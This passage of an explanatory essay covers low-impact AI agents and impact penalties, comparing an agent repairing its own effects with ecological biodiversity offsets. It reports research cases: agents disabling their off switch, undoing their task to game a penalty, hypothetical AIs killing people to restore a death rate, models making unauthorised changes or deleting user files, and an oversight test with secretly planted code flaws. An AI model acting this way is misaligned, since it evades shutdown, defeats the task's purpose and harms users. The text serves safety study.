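# Should a low-impact agent be allowed to undo or compensate for its own effects?

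## Low-impact agents, ecological offsets and the two kinds of repair

A low-impact agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that loses reward for changing the world more than its task requires. Researchers have worked on the idea since the mid-2010s, hoping to make AI systems safer without first writing down everything that people care about. The agent's designers have to decide whether an effect still counts against it after it has undone the effect, as when it shuts a door it opened, or compensated for it, as when it replaces a vase it broke. Governments have faced a similar decision about land since the 1970s. Many of them let companies that build houses, roads and mines destroy habitat if they restore or protect habitat elsewhere, an arrangement called a biodiversity offset.

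### What a reward leaves out

Work on low-impact agents grew out of reinforcement learning, a training method in which an agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. The designer writes the rule that produces the reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives an example that later work keeps reusing. A robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can subtract points for broken vases, but then has to think of short-circuited sockets and damaged walls as well. Damage to anything the designer forgets doesn't reduce the reward, so the agent may cause it for a tiny gain on the task.

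This problem resembles the frame problem in AI, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The frame problem is how to specify everything an action does not change. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, point out that a designer who wants no side effects has to consider all of those things too.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, split the reward that the designer wants into a part about the task and a part about the environment. Designers can usually describe the first part, since the task is the reason they built the agent. The second part covers everything else, and they get it wrong more easily. But people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, an observation the paper takes from Rohin Shah and colleagues, so an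 agent that mostly leaves things alone will get much of the second part right. A general penalty on change should therefore do better than a list, although it is a coarse approximation and also discourages changes that people would have welcomed.

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) considers more powerful systems. A sufficiently capable AI could meet the goal "filter spam" by shutting down the internet, and could rid a patient of cancer by killing her. Adding safety clauses one at a time fails because the list has to grow with the AI's power. If the designer could instead limit impact in general, the AI would filter a few more messages and otherwise do nothing disruptive.

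Language models already make unauthorised changes in ordinary office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. It counted every change the user had not authorised, such as a comment on an internal ticket when the user had only asked for a reply to a customer. Models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of runs that met the user's goal. Many of these changes came from ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked first. On unambiguous tasks, the rate in successful runs was 4.1%. The benchmark did not measure how much harm the changes did.

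In July 2026, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI explained why GPT-5.6 had deleted some users' files (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). The model had tried to set up a temporary directory by redefining the variable that points to the user's home directory, and had deleted the home directory by mistake. The Decoder reported that two developers had complained of losing files irreversibly. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, had already given a very similar example, in which a user asks the assistant to clean up the desktop and it deletes everything there. It also warns that some actions, including sending an email, are difficult or impossible to reverse.

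*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly measured the side effects of language-model agents after training. Both the work on penalising side effects and the vocabulary come largely from reinforcement learning.

### The penalty and its parts

The *agent* is whatever chooses the actions, and the *environment* is what it acts on. A *state*, written s, describes the environment at one moment, including where the robot is, whether the front door is shut and whether the vase is whole. At each step the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical *reward*. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and training searches for a policy that collects a lot of reward over time. Most of this work assumes a "do nothing" action, or noop. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise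 relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines it as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

With these terms, most proposals for a low-impact agent fit one formula:

R(s) = task reward − λ × d(s, baseline)

The task reward is the reward the designer would have written without an impact penalty. The *baseline* is the state to which the agent's actual state is compared. It is usually the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing, though proposals differ on when the inaction starts. The *deviation measure* d turns the difference between the two states into a number. The weight λ (lambda) is the number of points subtracted from the task reward for each unit of deviation. The baseline and the deviation measure together form an *impact measure*.

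Armstrong and Levinstein wrote the formula as U = u − μR, where u is the goal, R the penalty and μ the weight. They put an upper limit on u so that the AI could not justify an enormous impact by an enormous success. Their baseline was a world in which the AI was never turned on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagined sending the start signal down a wire through an unstable gas, with a tiny chance that the gas would block it. One penalty they suggested involved describing the world by millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalizing the AI for shifting the probabilities of their values.

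Amodei and colleagues called such a penalty an "impact regularizer". They rejected the simplest version, which penalized the distance between the present state and the initial one, because the agent would resist every change, including changes that people made. Their improved version compared the agent's future with the future under a passive policy.

Neither paper settled how to compute d. An obvious candidate is to ask whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state, but Krakovna and colleagues showed in 2018 that this is too blunt: after one irreversible act the penalty is at its maximum, so a hundred broken vases cost no more than one. Their alternative, *relative reachability*, looks at every state x that the environment could be in and asks how much harder the agent has made it to get there:

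d(s, baseline) = average over all x of max(reach(baseline, x) − reach(s, x), 0)

Here reach(s, x) is 1 if the agent is already in x, gets smaller as the number of steps needed to reach x grows, and is 0 if no route exists. Breaking a vase cuts off all the states in which that vase is whole, and breaking a hundred vases cuts off far more states.

The weight λ determines whether the agent can do anything at all. Krakovna and colleagues contrast breaking a vase with making an omelette. Both involve breaking something irreversibly, but an omelette requires broken eggs, whereas the robot can walk around the vase. With a suitable λ, the penalty is large enough that the robot takes the detour but small enough that it still makes the omelette. Finding such a λ may be hard. Armstrong and Levinstein considered starting with a weight so large that the AI does nothing, then lowering it until the AI does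 something useful. They warned that a designer might take a million steps through the range where the AI does nothing, then skip the useful range and land in the dangerous one on the next step.

An experiment with language models shows a milder form of the trade-off. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents could do one another favours at the expense of an absent team. Among favours that could harm that team, penalising harmful favours cut the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. The penalty also cut the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. The experiment penalised harm to a particular party, which is easier to define than impact in general.

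The formula also depends on "do nothing" having a clear meaning. It has one in a small simulated world, but may not outside one. Amodei and colleagues noted that a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box is hardly passive, and Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI driving a car on a motorway.

### Reversal and compensation

*Repair* is any later action meant to cancel an earlier effect. It can be *reversal*, which returns the changed thing to its earlier state, or *compensation*, which leaves the change in place and provides something else that somebody judges to be worth as much. Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper gives an example of reversal. An agent must open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase indoors. Shutting the door undoes what the agent did and saves the vase. If the agent had broken the vase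 and bought another, that would have been compensation, because the first vase would still be broken.

A single penalty can treat the two kinds of repair as the same. Suppose a designer describes a house by two facts, whether the front door is shut and whether a vase stands on the hall table, and d is the number of these facts that differ from the baseline. Shopping earns 10 points, and λ is 3. A robot that leaves the door open and breaks the vase scores 10 − 3 × 2 = 4. If it shuts the door, it scores 7. If it also puts a new vase on the table, d drops to zero and it scores the full 10, the same as a robot that never broke anything. Each repair earns 3 points, even though the original vase may have been an heirloom that a new one can't replace.

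The result depends on which facts the designer chose. If the designer adds a third, whether the original vase is whole, the robot that shuts the door and buys a new vase scores 7. If the designer also adds a fourth, whether the household has spent money on anything besides the shopping, that robot scores 4, the same as if it had shut the door and left the table empty. It then has no reason to buy a vase.

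More elaborate measures face the same choice. On the podcast AXRP, the host Daniel Filan asked Victoria Krakovna what happens under relative reachability if the agent mends the vase. Krakovna answered that mending takes time, so states with an intact vase are still further away than if the agent had walked around it. Whether a different vase would count as a replacement depends on whether the designer's list of states distinguishes the two vases, and deciding whether it should requires knowing what the owner cares about. Krakovna also thought that an impact measure could probably not be both useful and neutral about human values. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) repeat an extreme illustration in which impact is measured by the mass displaced, so a slight disturbance to the planets' orbits would outweigh the death of everyone on Earth.

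AI research and ecology use the word *offsetting* differently. In AI research, it means an agent counteracting its own earlier effects, such as by shutting a door it opened. In ecology, it means compensating for lost habitat with gains elsewhere.

### How ecological offsets work

Regulators are supposed to allow an offset only as a last resort. The OECD's *Biodiversity offsets*, a survey from an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, sets out the usual order, known as the mitigation hierarchy:

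1. Avoid the damage, for instance by building somewhere else or outside the breeding season.
2. Minimise what the developer cannot avoid, by reducing how long, how intense or how widespread it is.
3. Restore the development site, as far as possible, to its original state.
4. Offset whatever damage remains.

Step 3 is reversal and step 4 is compensation, so the hierarchy ranks one above the other and puts prevention ahead of both. The penalty formula contains no such ranking. An agent will prefer prevention to repair, or a mended vase to a new one, only if the scores happen to come out that way. (Ecologists also speak of "restoration" when a developer improves a degraded site somewhere else to make up for the one it built on. That is still compensation.)

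The usual goal is *no net loss*, meaning that the gains from offsets should at least equal the losses from development. Some policies aim for a net gain. Since 2024, England has required most new developments to leave biodiversity 10% better off, and developers must maintain the improved habitat for at least 30 years. For a project to count as an offset in the strict sense, measurements must show that it provides the equivalent of what the development destroyed. Paying for a school or a research programme would not qualify. The gain can come from improving degraded habitat or protecting habitat that would otherwise have disappeared. A developer can do the work itself or buy credits from a "bank" of habitat that someone else manages. Under some schemes, it can also pay a fee that an agency spends on conservation.

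Offsets began in the United States, in response to the loss of wetlands, and in Germany, out of concern for how the landscape looked. According to the OECD, at least 42 countries now require them in some circumstances, and another 66 have policies that permit or guide voluntary offsets. The OECD estimates that there are about 13,000 projects, though patchy data make the total uncertain. They cover about 150,000 square kilometres. Three very large projects account for about 40% of that area, and more than 90% of sites are smaller than one square kilometre.

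The record of ecological offsets can inform the design of agents because offset rules and impact penalties can both credit a later repair against earlier damage. A regulator who approves a road in return for a new wetland has to decide what counts as equivalent, what would have happened to the land anyway, and how to check that the wetland exists and lasts. A designer whose penalty shrinks when a new vase appears faces the same questions. The comparison is limited because an agent with a backup can sometimes restore a deleted file exactly, whereas an ecosystem recovers slowly. Land developers also pay for repairs in money and can weigh a fine against a profit, while an agent only loses reward, in amounts its designer sets.

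## Find out what the penalty already rewards

The choice of baseline determines what an agent gains by repairing something, though designers often don't notice this. The penalty depends on the distance between the actual state and the baseline. If the baseline leaves out the agent's past effects, the agent is penalized for them until it removes them, but if the baseline includes them, removing them doesn't lower the penalty. The baseline also determines whether the agent will try to prevent changes that people make.

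Most researchers use one of three baselines. Here s_0 is the agent's starting state, s_t is the state after t steps, and N(s) is the state that follows s when the agent does nothing for one step.

| Baseline at step t | Formula | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | s_0 | The world as the agent found it |
| Initial inaction | N applied t times to s_0 | The world as it would be now had the agent done nothing since the start |
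| Stepwise inaction | N(s_{t−1}) | The world as it would be now had the agent done nothing in place of its latest action |

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) ties each baseline to an assumption about how the world comes to suit people. For the starting-state baseline, the assumption is that people have already arranged the world to suit them. For initial inaction, it is that processes under way at the start will do so. For stepwise inaction, it is that people and processes keep adjusting to whatever the agent has done, which leaves some of the repair to them.

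### The starting state

An agent with the starting-state baseline has a strong reason to clean up after itself. If it opens a door, it incurs a penalty on every step until the door is shut again, so it shuts the door. But it also incurs a penalty for changes it didn't cause. If the householder moves a vase to the kitchen, the agent can reduce its penalty by carrying the vase back.

Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour *interference*, and built a simulated restaurant to test for it. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent has to get to a goal square, and it takes the same number of steps whether it avoids the sushi or walks into it and knocks the dish off the belt. The sushi is uneaten in the starting state and eating it can't be reversed, so the agent scores best by keeping it from the customer. The penalty rewards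 this just as it rewards the agent for shutting a door it left open, because both keep the world closer to s_0.

Rewarding an agent for keeping its options open can also bring interference back. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues rewarded agents for remaining able to complete possible future tasks, and found that this could lead an agent to interfere with events around it.

### Initial inaction

The initial inaction baseline removes the reason to take the sushi. The customer would have eaten it if the agent had done nothing, so the baseline includes the eaten sushi. But it does not include the agent's own effects, so the agent can still reduce its penalty by undoing them.

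This goes wrong when the agent's effect was the purpose of the task. Suppose a vase on the last square of a conveyor belt will fall off and break on this step unless the agent lifts it off. Lifting it off earns 1 point. The episode lasts seven steps, and the agent loses 0.2 points for each step on which the vase's condition, whole or broken, differs from the baseline.

If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have been in pieces from the first step. An agent that lifts the vase and keeps it safe is therefore penalized 0.2 seven times for the vase being whole. Its total is 1 − 1.4 = −0.4, which is worse than the 0 it would have got by letting the vase break. It scores higher than either if it lifts the vase, collects the point and puts the vase back on the next step. The vase then breaks, the world matches the baseline again, and the agent is penalized only once, for a total of 1 − 0.2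 = 0.8.

A smaller penalty does not solve the problem. If the penalty is p per step, the agent's total is 1 − 7p for keeping the vase and 1 − p for putting it back. When p is below 1/7, the agent prefers keeping the vase to doing nothing, but for any p above zero it prefers putting the vase back to keeping it.

When the agent puts the vase back, it reverses its own effect and destroys the thing it was supposed to save. The same incentive produces good behaviour when the effect was only a means to the task. The shopping robot from the previous section earns 10 points and loses 3 for each fact about the door or the vase that differs from the baseline. Suppose the designer scores the house once, while the robot is at the shop. If the robot left the door open, the wind has also broken the vase, so both facts differ and the robot gets 10 − 6 = 4. If it shut the door on its way out, it gets 10.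 The initial inaction baseline encourages offsetting in both cases, though researchers disagree about whether a penalty should encourage it.

Naiff and Goel add that this baseline gives the agent a reason to reverse its past actions as far as it can, and doesn't account for harm the reversal itself may do. They worry most about reversals made long afterward, when other people have made decisions that rely on the change.

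### Stepwise inaction

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline to stop agents from undoing what they were rewarded for doing. They describe a robot that rescues things people have thrown away by mistake. Under the initial inaction baseline, it might rescue a vase, collect its reward and then throw the vase away.

Under the stepwise baseline, the agent receives a penalty of 0.2 for lifting the vase off the belt, because the vase would have broken on that step had the agent done nothing. On the next step, the comparison starts from a world in which the vase is already safe. Leaving it there adds no penalty, so the agent's total reward stays at 0.8. Putting it back on the belt adds another penalty of 0.2, because doing nothing would have left the vase whole, and the total reward falls to 0.6.

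| Total for the vase on the belt | Do nothing | Lift it and keep it | Lift it and put it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | −1.4 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Initial inaction | 0 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Stepwise inaction | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The starting-state baseline also gives the right result for the vase, because it compares outcomes with the starting state, when the vase was whole. The same comparison gives the wrong result for the sushi.

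The stepwise baseline prevents offsetting by penalizing the agent once for each action and then immediately making the effect part of the baseline. The agent also receives no penalty on any step when it does nothing, even if one of its earlier actions is about to cause harm.

### Inaction rollouts

In the example above, the vase breaks on the same step that the agent puts it back. On a longer belt, the simple stepwise comparison would miss the damage. When the agent puts the vase down, the vase is still whole, as it would have been had the agent done nothing. When it falls off and breaks a few steps later, the comparison starts from a world in which the vase was already on the belt and would have broken anyway, so the agent isn't penalized.

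The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*, a simulation of what happens if the agent does nothing from some point on. The designer runs one from the state after the agent's action and another from the baseline, then compares them. If the agent has just put a vase on the belt, the vase breaks in the first simulation and survives in the second, so the agent is penalized for the breakage before it happens.

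Turner and colleagues compare the two simulations at a single future step, which is simple but misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every future step and give later steps less weight. If V(s) is the value of state s by some standard, such as how easily the agent can reach a particular other state, they replace it with

RV(s) = (1 − γ) × [V(s) + γV(N(s)) + γ²V(N(N(s))) + …]

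where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The closer γ is to 1, the more the distant future counts.

Rollouts penalize the agent for delayed harm but give it no reason to prevent that harm later. Lindner and colleagues show this with the front door. When the robot opens the door, the rollout predicts an open door and a broken vase, so the robot immediately loses 6 of its 10 points and can't regain them by shutting the door. If the penalty counts every difference, shutting the door would lose it another 6 points, because doing nothing would now leave the door open and break the vase, and shutting the door changes both facts. The robot would score 4 if it walked away and −2 if it shut the door. A penalty that counts only losses would deduct little or nothing for shutting the door, but the robot would still gain nothing by doing so.

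The same problem has higher stakes when the agent is driving a car. Suppose the agent earns 10 points for driving down a straight road to its destination, and a pedestrian is crossing at a red light on the way. Once the car has accelerated, it keeps moving at a constant speed unless the agent does something. When the agent accelerates, the car hits the pedestrian in the rollout, so the agent loses h points. From then on, hitting the pedestrian is what happens if the agent does nothing, so driving through the light adds no further penalty. Braking doesn't recover the h points, and it delays the reward and may add a penalty for departing from the default.

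No value of h makes the agent drive off and then stop at the light. The agent runs the pedestrian over for a net gain if h is below 10, and never sets off if h is above 10. The initial inaction baseline compares the outcome with one where the car is still parked and the pedestrian is unhurt, so the agent would avoid the h-point penalty by stopping.

Lindner and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the assumption that the agent does nothing after its current action. For example, an agent that is about to jump gets no credit for its plan to land safely. They suggest simulating what the agent would actually do next. An agent that intended to brake could then accelerate without being penalized for a collision. But once the car was moving, doing nothing would still mean running the red light, so an agent that reconsidered its plan on the road could run it without penalty.

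Naiff and Goel discuss having the agent commit to a whole plan for a fixed number of steps and comparing the result with doing nothing for that long. This amounts to an initial inaction baseline that restarts with every plan. A robot that opened and shut the door within one plan would benefit from shutting it. The agent would still have a reason to undo the purpose of its task within the plan, and the comparison would leave out any harm after the plan ended.

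Rollouts also fail when doing nothing would be disastrous. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving along a winding road, where letting go of the wheel at any moment would cause a crash. The crash would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent is not penalized for spilling it. A baseline that followed the road would solve this, but the designer would need to know in advance that the task involved a road.

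### The gridworld experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested all three baselines in *gridworlds*, simulated rooms where the agent moves one square at a time. They combined each baseline with relative reachability and two other deviation measures. *Unreachability*, the coarser measure that relative reachability was meant to replace, depends only on how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. *Attainable utility*, proposed by Turner and colleagues, depends on how well the agent could still pursue other goals.

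Some measures counted every difference from the baseline, and others counted only losses. "Discounted" versions treated a state as less reachable the more steps away it was, while "undiscounted" versions depended only on whether the agent could reach it at all. The agents learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes. For every combination, the researchers tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the best. They scored behaviour from 0 (the failure they were testing for) to 1 (the best possible result) and averaged the scores over 20 runs.

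In the sushi restaurant, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 with the starting-state baseline, because the agent took the sushi off the belt, and close to 1 with either inaction baseline. Unreachability did not lead to interference even with the starting-state baseline, but only because the agent could never get back to the starting state, so the penalty was always at its maximum and did not affect the agent's choices.

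In the vase test, an agent without any penalty scored 0.98. An agent penalised using discounted relative reachability with the initial inaction baseline scored 0. It lifted the vase off the belt, collected its 50 points and put the vase back. Every version that counted all differences led to the same behaviour, even with the best of the eight weights, as we might expect from the sums above. With the stepwise baseline, every measure did well.

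In a third test, the agent had to push a box out of its way. Pushing it down wedged it permanently in a corner, while pushing it to the right took slightly longer but left it movable. Unreachability failed with all three baselines, since either push made it impossible to restore the exact baseline state. Relative reachability and attainable utility passed with all three.

One measure, undiscounted relative reachability, passed all three tests with initial inaction. It penalizes only changes that nobody can reverse. Lifting the vase off the belt adds no penalty because the agent can always put it back, so actually putting it back would not lower the penalty. This combination should also give the shopping robot a reason to shut the door, since the broken vase would be a permanent loss, although the experiments did not test that.

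It has two drawbacks. First, the agent isn't penalized for a mess that it could clean up but doesn't. Second, in a fourth test, the agent would be switched off before reaching its goal unless it disabled its off switch, and it disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses. When the penalty counted all differences, the agent left the switch alone, but in the vase test it put the vase back.

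Turner and colleagues ran their own experiments on *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), the penalty built on attainable utility. The designer supplies a set of extra reward functions, which the agent does not try to maximise. For each function i, Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could still collect under that function if it took action a in state s and then pursued that function alone. The penalty is

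penalty(s, a) = sum over i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|

The designer divides this by the sum of the Q_i(s, nothing) terms, multiplies the result by λ, and subtracts that from the task reward. The baseline is stepwise because the formula compares each action with doing nothing in the same state.

The extra functions don't have to describe anything people care about. Turner and colleagues used 30 random ones and found that as few as five were enough. Breaking or trapping something tends to affect the agent's ability to pursue many different goals, so the change shows up even when the goals are random.

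The researchers built five tests. In Options, the agent should avoid wedging a crate in a corner. In Damage, it should not bump into a person pacing back and forth. In Correction, it should leave its off switch alone. In Offset, it should rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and not put it back on the belt. In Interference, it should let a moving pallet reach a person. The agent could earn 1 point for the task. When the researchers evaluated it, they deducted 2 points for the side effect, but they did not include that deduction in the agent's reward.

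| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP (stepwise baseline) | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, initial inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, counting only losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
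| AUP without a simulator | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, initial inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

Only the two agents with the initial inaction baseline failed Offset. The agent without a penalty passed, as it nearly always did in Krakovna and colleagues' vase test. An agent without a penalty has no reason to put a rescued vase back on the belt, so the penalty created this behaviour.

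The Correction results show how much a rollout can matter. Suppose the only extra reward function gives 1 point for every step the agent is switched on, and future reward is discounted by γ = 0.996 per step. The agent has two steps in which to disable its off switch. If it does so on the first, it can collect 1/(1 − γ) = 250 points. If it does nothing on the first, it can still disable the switch on the second, and the formula gives 249. The penalty is the difference, only 1 point, even though disabling the switch determines whether the agent stays on or shuts down. A rollout in which the agent keeps doing nothing ends in shutdown, so the penalty is far larger. The version without a simulator could not run this comparison, and it disabled the switch.

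None of these tests included a door that the agent ought to shut. The stepwise baseline passed them all, but an agent that never repaired anything could do the same, so we can infer little from these results about how the baseline handles damage worth repairing.

### Larger environments and language models

These methods proved hard to use outside small gridworlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) attributes this to the work needed to estimate reachability, which grows with the square of the number of states, so a world with a million states has a trillion pairs of states to check. AUP needs only one estimate for each extra reward function.

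*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) tested simple impact penalties in larger simulated worlds, where agents had to create or remove patterns of cells without disturbing others. The penalties almost always made the agents worse at their tasks. On one difficult task, even mild penalties nearly stopped the agent from finding the exit and made it no safer.

The stepwise comparison is still common. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses it for the reasons Turner and colleagues gave: it does not penalize the agent repeatedly for one action, or at all for doing nothing. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares each action with a reference action and subtracts a penalty for the risk of doing more harm. One of its examples is surgery that leaves early-stage patients worse off than a less invasive treatment would have. Both options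 start from the patient's present condition, so both already include any harm from earlier treatment.

Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All's Well That Ends Well*, took a different approach and tested it in gridworlds. Their agent pays for increases in its distance from the baseline and gets points back for decreases. In Naiff and Goel's notation, the penalty for a step is

γ × d(s_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) − d(s_t, b_t)

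where b_t is the baseline at step t. When these terms are added up over an episode, with later ones discounted, the intermediate distances cancel. *All's Well That Ends Well* proves that the total depends only on the agent's final impact. If γ is 1 and breaking a vase raises d by 1, the agent pays 1 when it breaks the vase and gets 1 back if a later repair returns d to zero. A completed repair therefore wipes out the whole charge, however long the damage lasted. On the conveyor belt with an initial inaction baseline, the agent would score 0.8 for keeping the vase and 1 for putting it back. The incentive to destroy the vase is smaller than before, but it is still there.

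AUP has also moved from gridworlds to language models. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted it so that weaker AI models could restrain a stronger one. In place of extra reward functions, they used "overseers", which can be anything that gives an action a score. At each step, the system compares the scores for every proposed action with the scores for a cautious baseline action, a_0, and adds up the differences. It then picks the action with the highest value of

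usefulness − λ × total difference

The designer does not have to guess λ. After every action, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, where 0 means no harm, and updates the weight:

new λ = old λ + η × (ℓ − α)

Here α is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment to λ. With η = 0.3 and α = 0.05, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 harmless actions to bring λ back down after one harmful action. Overman and Bayati proved that the average loss converges to α or less, provided the baseline action is harmless and a large enough λ always makes the system choose it.

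The experiment tested the method on 300 real software issues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches of increasing thoroughness for each issue, and half the time it was secretly told to insert a security flaw in the most thorough one. The least thorough patch served as the baseline. Ten overseers, all running the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch after seeing it alongside four random files from the project.

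| Method | Patches chosen with a planted flaw | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the baseline patch | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Overseers, α = 0.05 | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Overseers, α = 0.25 | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of flawed patches stayed close to the target, but at α = 0.05 the system solved about half as many issues as it did without oversight.

Overman and Bayati also compared their method with AUP at a fixed λ, in a gridworld where an agent had to reach a goal without harming animals whose numbers rose and fell with the seasons. The two methods did harm on about the same share of steps (22.9% and 22.5%), but the adjustable penalty earned 70 points and the fixed one earned 62. In winter, when there were few animals, the agent with the fixed penalty stood still for up to 33 steps in a row.

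This version of AUP is still stepwise and gives no credit for repair. The loss can never be negative, so a harmful action adds the same amount to the average whether or not the agent later repairs the damage. The proof also assumes that the baseline action is harmless in every state. That was reasonable for the software test, since each issue was a separate problem and no patch could leave damage for the next one to fix. In a longer job, an agent might delete a file that another program would need an hour later. If the baseline action were doing nothing, the agent could let that program fail and record no loss for waiting.

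A second experiment used text adventure games in which players face moral choices. The loss counted only violations beyond those of the least harmful option available, so that the agent would not be penalized for lacking a good choice. The agent would also avoid a penalty if its own earlier decisions had removed the better options and it then took the least harmful one left.

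## Separate the effects to repair from the results to keep

An agent can gain by undoing any of its effects under the initial inaction baseline, but none of them under the stepwise baseline. Most people would want something in between. A robot that goes shopping should shut the front door behind it, but it shouldn't take the groceries back to the shop. The open door is an *instrumental effect*, a change the agent makes only as a means to the task. The groceries in the kitchen are a *task effect*, a change that is part of what the task was for. Researchers disagree about whether an impact penalty can separate the two and, if not, whether an agent should offset anything.

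### Curing a disease and restoring the death rate

The standard case against offsetting comes from *Low impact*, an article by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the website Arbital. In his example, a powerful AI has to cure cancer with as little impact as possible. Its model of the world includes the global death rate. The cure lowers that rate, so the AI kills enough people to bring it back up.

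A smaller version shows how much depends on how the designer describes the world. Suppose a disease will kill 100 people in a town this year. The agent earns 50 points for curing them. At the end of the year, it loses 0.1 points for each unit of difference from the initial inaction baseline, in which all 100 are dead.

| What the agent does | Score if the designer counts total deaths | Score if the designer lists each resident as alive or dead |
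|---|---|---|
| Cures the patients and stops | 40 | 40 |
| Cures them and kills 100 other people | 50 | 30 |
| Cures them and later kills them | 50 | 50 |

Killing other people is a form of compensation, and the more detailed description removes the agent's reason to do it. Killing the patients is reversal, which restores the baseline exactly, so the agent has a reason to do it under both descriptions. Adding more detail about the residents won't remove that reason.

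Yudkowsky considered exempting everything that follows from completing the task. That would exempt people living longer, but it would also exempt harmful effects. If the task is to paint every car pink, the AI might use paint made of self-replicating nanomachines, and their spread would be exempt too. A rule that exempts people noticing their pink cars but not nanomachines eating bystanders has to include what people value, and researchers had turned to low impact to avoid specifying that.

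Yudkowsky also considered having the agent allow only the usual consequences of its task, but this rule could permit harm that the agent should prevent. Most ways of painting a car pink lead its owner to notice, and very few lead to an outbreak of nanomachines, so the rule would allow the first and forbid the second. However, an AI told to shut down a nuclear power plant should do its best to prevent a release of radioactivity, even if a typical shutdown would release some.

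### Plans that are safe only when finished

Alex Turner, who introduced the stepwise baseline, concluded in 2018 that a low-impact agent shouldn't offset its effects. Turner thought a low-impact plan should have low impact in each part as well as overall. An agent that never offsets doesn't have to make value judgements about which effects to offset. If the agent makes a mistake, people can switch it off and do the offsetting themselves.

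Turner's further reason concerns interruption. Somebody may need to switch the agent off halfway through a plan, and a plan that relies on a later repair is most dangerous at that point. For example, juggling bombs has little impact only as long as the juggler keeps going.

In the comments on Turner's proposal, one critic objected that this makes the order of the steps matter too much. An agent that builds a nuclear reactor before adding the safety features incurs a large penalty for the accident its half-built reactor would cause, while an agent that starts with the safety features avoids that penalty, even though both end up with the same power station. The critic found this wacky and dangerous. Given Turner's worry about interruption, though, it looks like an advantage, because only the second agent can stop at any point without leaving a hazard.

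The objection is stronger when no safe order exists. The critic imagined creating an intelligent species to live on a single planet. The species would spread to many others if left alone, but a stern talk would persuade it to stay. The plan as a whole is reasonable, but its first step is alarming on its own, and the talk can't come first. Driving on a motorway is a more ordinary case, because a driver who stops acting will crash.

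Turner answered that an impact measure doesn't need to permit every sensible plan, as long as it permits some low-impact way of reaching the goal. For example, an agent that mustn't drive could build a self-driving car and start it with a single action. The critic wanted an argument that such a substitute would exist whenever the original plan was needed. The critic also noticed that the car would be harder to interrupt than the agent. This weakens Turner's case, because ease of interruption was one of the reasons for forbidding offsetting.

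The self-driving car exposes another gap, since an agent can build the offset into its first action. Suppose in the town it gives each patient a drug that cures the disease and then kills the patient on the day the disease would have. The deaths in the simulated future are the same as if the agent had done nothing, so a stepwise penalty on deaths is zero. Turner wasn't sure this drug should count as offsetting, but recognised that allowing offsets set up in advance would bring back most of the original problem. Penalising each later movement of the self-driving car separately would close the gap but also rule out the car.

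Neither side had a way to choose the right effects. The critic admitted not knowing how a penalty could pick them out without a value judgement, and became more pessimistic about impact measures in general during the exchange.

### Making the task reward protect the result

Victoria Krakovna argued in 2020 that offsetting instrumental effects is good but offsetting task effects is bad. She proposed keeping the initial inaction baseline, which encourages both kinds of offsetting, and writing the task reward so that the agent does no better by undoing the result. She thought it reasonable to expect designers to describe what the agent should achieve.

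One way to do this is to reward the agent in every state where the task is done. Suppose the conveyor-belt agent from the previous section earns 1 point on each of the seven steps that the vase is whole, instead of once for lifting it. With the same penalty of 0.2 per step, keeping the vase scores 7 × (1 − 0.2) = 5.6, while lifting it and putting it back on the next step scores 0.8.

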